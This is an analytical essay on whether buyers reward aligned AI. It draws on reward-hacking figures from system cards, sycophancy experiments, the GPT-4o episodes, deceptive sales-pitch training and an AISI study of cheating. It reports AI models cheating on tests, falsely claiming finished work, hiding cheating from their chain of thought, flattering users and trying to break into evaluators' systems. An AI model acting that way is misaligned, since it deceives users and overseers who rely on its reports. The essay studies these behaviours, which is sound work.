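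The 2026 figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6.

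Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It reports that, in training tasks all the models shared, automated judges flagged 0.59 percent of sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent with Mythos 5.1 because the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. Cheating that earned a reward fell to about 0.06 percent of sessions in a large group of coding tasks, from between 0.12 and 0.44 percent for earlier models.

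Attempts were far more common than successes. Recent models looked for answers or hidden tests outside the materials they had been given in roughly 20 to 28 percent of sessions, though Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad often depends on the context. The gap suggests that successes were rare in large part because the training tasks were well guarded, and a customer's own systems may be less so.

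New skills also bring new ways to cheat. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 to operate computers through their screens, some tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. The company then tested its models on other tasks with a login page and no password, and every model tried to get past the login page in every task. About half of the computer-use training tasks rewarded cheating or left room for it, and the company withdrew them from future training. It had checked many of them with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes. In a later post about its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training "becomes harder as models advance."

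### Whether complaints made the difference

The fall in cheating fits the optimistic argument, since cheating hurt buyers and the next versions did less of it. It is less clear that buyers caused the improvement.

Anthropic credited the progress in the Claude 4 models to closer monitoring during training, training tasks that were harder to exploit, and new tests that it ran throughout training. It also set up a rapid-response programme that used trained human reviewers, rather than customers, to recognise reward hacks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it again mostly credited better training tasks and rewards, together with monitoring. It cited users' reports on one narrower point, the model's overconfidence, and said they gave it no reason to think the new model was worse than earlier ones. Anthropic thus used customers' reports where it had no good test of its own, but it did not say that they had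 led it to fix anything.

This doesn't show that customers were irrelevant. A system card is a technical document, and an engineer explaining how a fault was fixed may not mention who wanted it fixed. Anthropic sells coding agents to people who would be angry to find fake code in their programs, and it presumably knew that before anyone complained. Competition can influence a developer that expects to lose sales, as well as one that has already lost them.

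But a developer has another reason to stop special-casing, which would apply even if it had no customers. An agent that earns rewards by writing in the expected answers isn't learning to program. The company is paying for computing power to teach it the wrong skill, and the agent's test scores will overstate what it can do. The developer's interest, the buyer's interest and alignment all favor fixing this, so the improvement is little evidence of what would happen if they conflicted.

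We can look for buyers' influence by comparing faults that hurt them with faults that hurt other people. Mythos 5.1 fits a market explanation fairly well. Anthropic found it less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, all of which harm the customer. But it was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to help simulated users with harmful requests, and its overall score for misaligned behaviour was slightly worse.

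Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, fits this pattern less well. Anthropic tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the victim is usually the customer. An attacker had a 7.1 percent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 83.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the new model also refused 84.3 percent of harmful coding requests, such as requests to write malware, up from 66.6 percent for the old one. The customer who makes such a request gains nothing from the refusal. Regulation, reputation or the company's own values must explain at least part of that improvement, and they could explain part of the improvement in coding too.

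### Keeping a model that lies

OpenAI's o3 counts against the optimistic argument. In 2025 users noticed the model's falsehoods, which satisfies the argument's first two steps, but many kept using it. A worked example shows why a sensible buyer might keep using such a model.

Suppose a software firm gives an AI agent 100 tasks a month, and each finished task is worth $100. An honest agent finishes 80 tasks and admits that it failed at the other 20, so it is worth $8,000 a month. A more capable agent finishes 88 but falsely reports success on the other 12. If each false report costs the firm $50 in wasted time, the dishonest agent is worth $8,800 minus $600, or $8,200, and the firm should choose it. The honest agent is the better choice only if a false report costs more than about $67.

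If the firm can reliably check each task for $5, it can limit its losses from false reports to $500 a month, however much damage they would do undetected. The dishonest agent is then worth at least $8,300, and the firm would pay at most $500 more for an honest version, since that is what it would save on checking. A programmer who can run the code, or a reader who can look up a fact, is in roughly this position. This may be partly why o3's users complained but kept using it.

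Now suppose the tasks are longer, so that checking one costs $20 and an undetected false report costs $300. Checking everything costs $2,000, which is still less than the $3,600 the firm would lose to false reports. The dishonest agent is now worth $6,800, and the firm should switch to the honest one. An honest version of the more capable agent would be worth $2,000 a month more. Customers should therefore be willing to pay more for honesty as they give AI agents longer tasks.

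But people check work less when checking is expensive. A firm that believes the dishonest agent will credit it with 100 finished tasks, worth $10,000, while the honest agent has admitted to 20 failures. Until buyers discover the false reports, they may favor the dishonest agent.

Competition between developers also affects how much the market rewards honesty. Buyers still preferred the dishonest agent when checking was cheap because it finished eight more tasks than its rival. If another company offers an honest agent that finishes 87 tasks, that agent is worth $8,700 and buyers will clearly prefer it. Honesty therefore matters most when the leading products are about equally capable, and least when one developer is well ahead, because that developer can sell a model even if its customers complain about it. It still has reason to fix the lying, since an honest version would be worth more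 to them, but it can make other improvements first.

Anthropic's figures for 2025 and OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o both fit the forum commenter's prediction that companies would soon reduce the lying users noticed. Customers can apparently keep buying a flawed product and still get a better one later, because the developer wants to sell them the next version.

However, the incentive weakens as the fault becomes rarer. If a firm's work resembled Anthropic's training tasks, 1,000 sessions a month would contain about six clearly false reports at Claude Opus 4.6's rate and two at Mythos 5.1's. At $300 each, the improvement would save the firm about $1,200 a month, and eliminating the rest would save only about $540 more. A buyer may sensibly stop caring at that point, but someone worried about what a much more capable system would do with the same tendency would still care.

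### Whether safety sells

Anthropic advertises alignment. In its 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5, it reported that the model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour such as deception, and presented feedback from early customers directly afterwards. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic gives buyers a selfish reason to care about honesty, which is that people increasingly rely on AI models to get work done. In one test it describes there, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of training sessions in which Claude had concealed code changes from an automated grader. When the model was asked to summarise the work, its summaries disclosed the concealed changes 96.2 percent of the time.

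A company wouldn't publish such things if it thought they put customers off. But they cost little to publish, and regulators, journalists and possible employees read them too. Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product is also weak evidence of demand for safety. It is probably true of most businesses, but nobody asks for a less comfortable aeroplane seat either, and airlines still sell many of them. The remark doesn't show how much buyers will give up to get a safer product, which is what matters.

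It is hard to tell from sales of AI models whether buyers reward visible alignment, because alignment is sold together with a model's other qualities. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5. Opus is also more capable, and it misled users less on most of the behaviours that Anthropic tested. A customer who pays extra for Opus might want the honesty, the capability or both.

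Claude Fable 5 comes closer to separating demand for alignment from demand for other qualities. Anthropic reported that its alignment was similar to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone who paid more for Fable 5 was probably paying for something else. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, called it the best publicly available model because it could help with work for which earlier models weren't worth consulting. The review also advised that readers often use another model, since Fable 5 was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8. This is one reviewer's opinion, but most buyers probably weigh capability, speed and price first.

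Customers who change supplier after a controversy are also hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot's maker signs a military contract and a million people switch to a competitor within a week. They may well be acting on principle, but the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed, so they haven't rewarded alignment in the product. They are punishing the company for its politics, and a different contract might drive away people with the opposite politics. A company with a reputation for caution may also attract customers who have never compared its models' honesty with anyone else's. This would be closer to the ESG effect Scher described than to a selfish preference for a better AI.

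The pattern of switching could help distinguish these motives. If customers left over reliability, they would mostly be those whose work the model had spoiled, and they would stay away until it improved. If they left over politics, switching should follow the news and vary with customers' political opinions. If they left over capability, they would move when a rival released a stronger model, and many would return when their old supplier caught up. The cleanest evidence would come from offering buyers two equally capable versions of the same model that differ in price and in how often they make false reports.

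In a dispute over Claude Fable 5, customers reacted to one kind of hidden fault. At launch, Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness at helping people develop advanced language models, according to a passage from its *System Card* quoted by readers on Hacker News. The company said this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. Users could see the model's other safeguards, such as those for biology and cybersecurity, but not this one, so a customer could receive deliberately weakened help without knowing it.

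The safeguard affected only about 0.03 percent of queries and 0.1 percent of organisations. Critics answered that far more customers would worry about it. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could now suspect sabotage, and nervous customers will use a model less. Soon after launch Anthropic revised the system card to make clear that the safeguard was no longer different in nature from the others.

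The episode supports the optimistic argument up to a point. Customers disliked having a product that secretly worked against them, and Anthropic changed it quickly. But customers learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it, and hardly any of them could have discovered it through use. The fix was also easy because Anthropic knew exactly what it had built and could make it visible, whereas a developer that finds an unwanted tendency in a model has no such simple fix.

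## When buyers prefer the less aligned system

Customers objected to the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 because it gave them worse help than they had asked for. Other faults give customers something they like. A restaurant owner with a poor plan for a second branch may enjoy hearing from a chatbot that the plan is brilliant, and a shop may profit from an AI system that exaggerates in the shop's advertisements. Neither buyer has an obvious reason to complain, and a developer that fixes the fault could lose the sale.

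The chatbot's praise is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Any harm usually falls on the customer, so a selfish buyer ought to want less sycophancy. Researchers have run several experiments to test whether buyers do.

### From approval to training

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, people typically compare two answers to the same question. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement high scores. Sharma and colleagues examined a set of Anthropic's comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, as *Do Large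 Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Even a weak preference for agreement among the people rating a chatbot can make it agree much more often. Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with them 55 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A standard reward model turns this into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds that the chatbot agrees by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree 88 percent of the time afterward.

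Researchers disagree about how much of this bias developers can remove. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more comparisons can't help, because a comparison records which answer someone chose but not whether they chose it for being better or for being agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a possible fix, a constraint that stops training from making the model more agreeable while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. If such a constraint works, developers can remove much of the bias, and the main question is how much approval they would lose by doing so.

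In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

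Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

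OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI had thus supplied what its measurements showed customers liked, then decided to give those measurements less weight.

Users also did much to expose the problem. According to an essay on jasmi.news, people tested the model with ever sillier prompts, including a plan to sell excrement on a stick, and shared its enthusiastic replies. Users had given the flattery a thumbs-up when it praised their own ideas, but the people mocking it were mostly looking at praise for ideas they knew were bad.

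### Enjoyment, reflection and interest

What users enjoy can differ from what they would choose on reflection, and both can differ from what serves them. The restaurant owner enjoys hearing that the plan is brilliant but, if asked beforehand, would probably have chosen a frank adviser. Whether frankness serves the owner depends on the plan. If the second branch would lose $50,000 and a frank answer has a 10 percent chance of stopping it, that answer is worth $5,000 to the owner, though the owner may still give it a thumbs-down. If the plan is sound and the criticism mistaken, flattery would have served the owner better.

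The jasmi.news essay describes the GPT-4o episode as a conflict between first- and second-order preferences (what people want and what they want to want). It also retells an analogy by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion dollars and must hire an adult to manage it. A sycophant who lets the child spend the money on sweets may well get the job. The analogy is a bit unfair to adult customers, who often know what they are doing when they look for comfort. Someone whose father has just died may want sympathy from a chatbot rather than a second opinion.

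People don't always prefer the frank adviser on reflection, but they do tend to say they want honesty in general. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The experiments show how much people still value honesty when an AI system disagrees with them.

### What people preferred in experiments

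*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how readily 11 AI models took the user's side. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

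The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI answer that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to use the system again. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the chatbot experiment, willingness to repair the relationship was 10 percent lower.

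The live experiment, though, compared something close to an ordinary chatbot with an unusually severe one. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, while the researchers had instructed the other to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It is not surprising that people preferred the sycophantic one, but it is perhaps more surprising that they rated its quality only 9 percent higher.

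Participants also called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the severe one, so their ratings may not show a taste for flattery. A seller can reasonably cater to people who know they are being flattered and enjoy it, but people who think they are getting an independent opinion are mistaken about the product and might want a different one if they found out.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made a fairer comparison. They tested a sycophantic chatbot against a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides and a challenging one that questioned the user's reasoning. In one of their studies, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with each of the three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they would most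 want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

The people who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study, 228 people rated what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, and they valued emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from an AI system. Many users apparently choose a chatbot because they feel understood by it, even though they would not have asked it for that.

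A third study by the same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks to look at longer-term effects. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than users of the neutral one did. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had labelled this measure exploratory, and the users did not spend less time with other people. In another test by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict any more than one with the neutral chatbot did. Part of the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have depended on how harsh their comparison chatbot was.

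Unlike either team, Naveed and Fain tested an ordinary chatbot alongside specially built ones, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The versions had similar general knowledge, but when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the default version 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

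Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same chatbots to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

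These ratings would give a developer a reason to avoid the accurate version, but not to add flattery to the default. However, participants never saw the accuracy scores, which came from separate tests, so they did not knowingly choose a less reliable assistant. The instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. If they disliked the tone, a developer could sell an accurate assistant that disagrees more politely.

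### Evidence that extra flattery lowers demand

The main evidence against the fear that markets will make AI systems increasingly sycophantic comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave about 1,500 Americans 10 decisions each, from a set of 30 that economists commonly study, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to a version that the researchers had told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

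The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the boosted version. Yet after using the ordinary chatbot, people who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite. If the advice had pushed people further the way they already leaned, the two sides should have ended up further apart.

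The extra flattery eliminated this convergence, but it did not leave people further apart than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and allow for it, while still learning from what the chatbot tells them. Ordinary sycophancy may therefore do less damage than the number of flattering sentences would suggest.

To measure demand, the researchers asked participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They carried out this choice for 1 percent of participants, so each person's answer had a small chance of counting. Extra sycophancy made people 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from an average of 65 percent. It also lowered their ratings of usefulness and enjoyment. These effects are tiny, and the one on demand is statistically weak, but none suggests that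 people want more flattery. The model had a larger effect on demand, with participants about 5 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on the older GPT-4o.

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent standard opening messages from the 30 tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1. All gave more support than opposition, but none was as sycophantic as the boosted chatbot. The first few models in the sample were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year).

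This is good evidence that companies aren't competing to flatter their users more on decisions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about a long conversation on a failing marriage, because the comparison covered only the models' first replies to economic questions. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the default, so it can't show whether customers would welcome one.

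### How the results fit together

The experiments look contradictory if the question is whether people like sycophancy. They mostly agree once we look at which systems each team compared:

| Study | Systems compared | Subject | What people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | About as flattering as commercial models; severe | Personal conflicts | The flattering one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering; neutral; challenging | Personal situations | The flattering one, with 54.6% of choices |
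| Naveed and Fain | Default; accurate | Policy debates | The default |
| Naveed and Fain | Default; two more flattering versions | Policy debates | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to ChatGPT; more flattering | Economic decisions | The one similar to ChatGPT, slightly |

People seem to like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level of flattery they like best. Years of training on approval could explain this. If so, competition would keep sycophancy roughly where it is. A developer would lose customers by making its chatbot much more flattering or much franker, even if the franker chatbot served them better.

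The bliss point is an explanation after the fact, and the type of task could account for some of the same differences. Many of the economic tasks paid participants for good decisions, so empty praise could cost them money. Someone who asks whether they treated their sister badly can't check the reply against a known answer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people were keener to consult the chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones, which suggests they wanted information from it more than approval.

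The way researchers measure preference also matters, because people have more reason to think about what they want when a choice has consequences than when they are only rating a chatbot. But the consequences in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were slight, since the most anyone could win was a few minutes with a preferred chatbot. None of these experiments involved customers paying for a subscription. Even a consequential choice shows only what buyers want, which may not be what is good for them.

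OpenAI's A/B test is harder to reconcile with a bliss point, because users apparently liked an update that was more sycophantic than the version before it. The update also changed other things, including the model's memory and the freshness of its data, and users may have liked those changes. Or they may have enjoyed the extra flattery for a few days but would have tired of it. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying flattery in small steps, from well below the default to well above it, over several weeks.

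People also differ widely around the average bliss point. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating. They detected it by comparing chatbots or presenting their own work as someone else's, and they wrote instructions to make the model blunter. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. Because the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, they mostly found people who had noticed it, so we can't estimate from their results how many users never do.

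If developers let users set the level of flattery, those who find it irritating can turn it down and will have little left to complain about, but those who turn it up may include the people it is most likely to harm.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes how users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, arguing that the model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying customers could keep GPT-4o.

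The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because newer models now offered more warmth and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). The campaign's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that some people tried to build their own copies. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

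Some of these customers told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative work to another model, and many wanted warmth, which is compatible with honesty. They were not simply demanding sycophancy, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update and they weren't asking for it back. But some of their complaints did concern alignment. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users disliked the newer models partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. These users were objecting to a feature meant to protect them. They may have been right that it did more harm than good in their own case, and an outsider can't easily tell.

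The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because only paying customers could choose it after August. Fortune estimated that the figure represented around 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. A group of that size still got a model restored within days, and OpenAI says that its feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of the newer models can choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had argued for this kind of choice in April 2025, on the grounds that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

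Within a year, buyers both sped up and slowed down OpenAI's move away from sycophancy. Public ridicule helped end the most sycophantic version, and a smaller number of committed customers then slowed the move away from a milder one. OpenAI eventually retired that model too, so customers who want a less protective product don't always get it.

### Systems that persuade other people

Buyers often want an AI system to influence someone else. A shop wants advertisements that sell and a politician wants speeches that win votes, so the person who judges the system's words isn't the one who pays for it. The system can have excellent direct alignment, meaning it does just what the shop wants, while misleading the shop's customers.

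El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train AI models to win over an audience. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions of real electronic goods from Amazon. Each model wrote two sales pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitches most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on new products, and the researchers used GPT-4o to look for claims that misrepresented the product.

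| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models made such claims even though they had been instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou showed real people pitches from Llama before and after the second kind of training, and the people preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

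El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 percent is the margin above 50 percent in contests between two pitches, so it doesn't mean a shop's revenue would grow by that much. The 14 percent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3 percent increase raised deception by only 5.7 percent.

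Many sellers would still accept this trade-off. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each choose between a shop's pitch and a rival's, and each sale earns $20. Using Llama's second method, the shop makes about 59 more sales than it would with evenly matched pitches, worth $1,180, and sends out about three more misleading pitches. The shop would prefer the untrained model only if each extra misleading pitch cost it more than roughly $370 in refunds, fines or lost goodwill. A refund on a watch case costs far less, but a fine could cost more, since American law forbids deceptive selling.

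The results for Qwen suggest that deception didn't always win customers. After training, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by about half, but its sales barely changed. A shop that knew this would have no selfish reason to choose the trained version, because it would take on legal risk for almost no extra sales. Some of the deception looks like a by-product of training on approval, similar to sycophancy, rather than something sellers need to compete.

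El and Zou ran the same experiment with election messages and social media posts. On nearly all their measures, harmful content became more common after training. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts while the trained model won up to 57.5 percent of contests. But training for approval evidently doesn't have to make a model less truthful, since the same method made Llama's posts more popular while reducing disinformation from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

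The simulated customers never received the products, so they couldn't return a case that turned out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. Real sellers of phone cases face all three risks. The incentive to use a persuasive but misleading system is probably stronger for sellers whose customers buy only once or can't check the claim afterwards, such as a company that says its food supplements extend life.

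## Misalignment that buyers cannot see

Many buyers of AI systems want an honest system and would pay for one, but they can't tell whether they have one. Similarly, someone who takes a supplement to live longer will never find out how long they would have lived without it.

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), economists generally accept that markets push companies to make safe products, as long as companies and customers both know how safe the products are. But the paper explains that buyers who can't assess a risk can't adjust what they pay, so a company that spends money on reducing the risk may never get that money back.

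Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected most buyers of AI to know little about its risks. Customers can't evaluate aviation software either, but neural networks are especially hard to evaluate because even specialists struggle to explain the networks' decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail exposes customers and everyone else to those failures, and it doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

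### Why use may not reveal a fault

A misaligned AI system can cost its buyer money for years without any event that reveals the problem, as a crash can reveal a fault in a plane. Its alignment is therefore a credence quality, one that the buyer can't judge even after using the product.

Buyers can miss some faults because they are rare. Suppose an accounting agent invents a figure once in 10,000 tasks, and a firm gives it 1,000 tasks a year. Even if the firm checks every task, it has slightly less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault in any given year. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without an invented figure. That would take 30 years, far longer than the firm will keep the agent. Yet if 100,000 firms use the agent in the same way, it will invent about 10,000 figures a year in total.

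Other faults take a long time to cause harm. A coding agent might leave a security hole that attackers find two years later. By then the customer may be using a different model, and the developer will have sold several newer ones. The customer may also be unable to tell whether the hole came from the agent, an employee or another company's software, in which case it has no reason to blame the agent's developer in particular.

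Unlike supplements, AI systems produce much of the evidence about themselves, which makes them harder to evaluate. A restaurant owner who asks an agent to check a year of accounts learns what the agent did mostly from its own report. If the agent checked only January and reported no problems, the owner might ask whether it had checked all twelve months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well such questions work. Its researchers gave AI models cybersecurity tasks that required hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task had rules about what the model could attack. The researchers counted a model as cheating if it took a shortcut that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution.

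AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which made 475 attempts. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The true rates are probably higher, because AISI used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases.

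When the researchers asked the models about their conduct, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model admitted the action but said that the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect misunderstandings rather than lies, but either way, a customer who asks the same question can't rely on the answer. Reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, was not enough to catch the cheating either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

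Buyers can't infer how often a model cheats from how capable it is, because AISI found no clear relationship between the two. Comparing models by trying them would also be difficult. Even a buyer who recognised every attempt to cheat would need nearly 400 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that the best and worst of these five cheated at different rates.

The tasks were unusual because they required hacking, and models may cheat more or less often in office work. But AISI was also much better at catching cheating than most customers would be. It had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert, but a restaurant owner probably has no system that would detect such an attempt.

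### How aligned systems can leave the market

Hidden faults can also drive good products out of a market. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) recounts, a car's owner may know about a fault that would cost thousands of dollars to repair, but a buyer can't detect it. Buyers therefore offer an average price that reflects the risk of getting a bad car, or "lemon". If this price is too low for the owners of good cars, they stop selling, and mostly lemons remain. Economists call this adverse selection.

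The same thing could happen to AI systems. Suppose an aligned system is worth $100 to its user and costs $70 to supply, while a misaligned one is worth $40 and costs $30. Buyers know what share of the systems on sale are misaligned, which we can call m, but not which ones they are. If they don't mind risk, the most they will offer for a system is its average value:

100(1 − m) + 40m = 100 − 60m

Sellers of aligned systems need at least $70, so they leave once m is more than one half.

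| Share misaligned | Buyers' offer | Profit on an aligned system | Profit on a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $94 | $24 | $64 |
| 30% | $82 | $12 | $52 |
| 50% | $70 | $0 | $40 |
| 60% | $64 | −$6 | $34 |
| 100%, after aligned sellers leave | $40 | None on sale | $10 |

Buyers would pay more than $70 for a system they knew to be aligned, and sellers would supply it at that price, but they can't make the deal because buyers can't tell which systems are aligned. Each aligned system would have created $30 of value above its cost, while each misaligned one creates only $10.

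With more than two levels of quality, the decline can happen in stages, which economists call a death spiral. Suppose equal numbers of systems are worth $100, $70 and $40 to buyers, and cost $75, $60 and $30 to supply. Buyers offer the average value, $70, so suppliers withdraw the best systems. The remaining systems are worth $55 on average, which is less than the middle group costs to supply, so only the worst are left.

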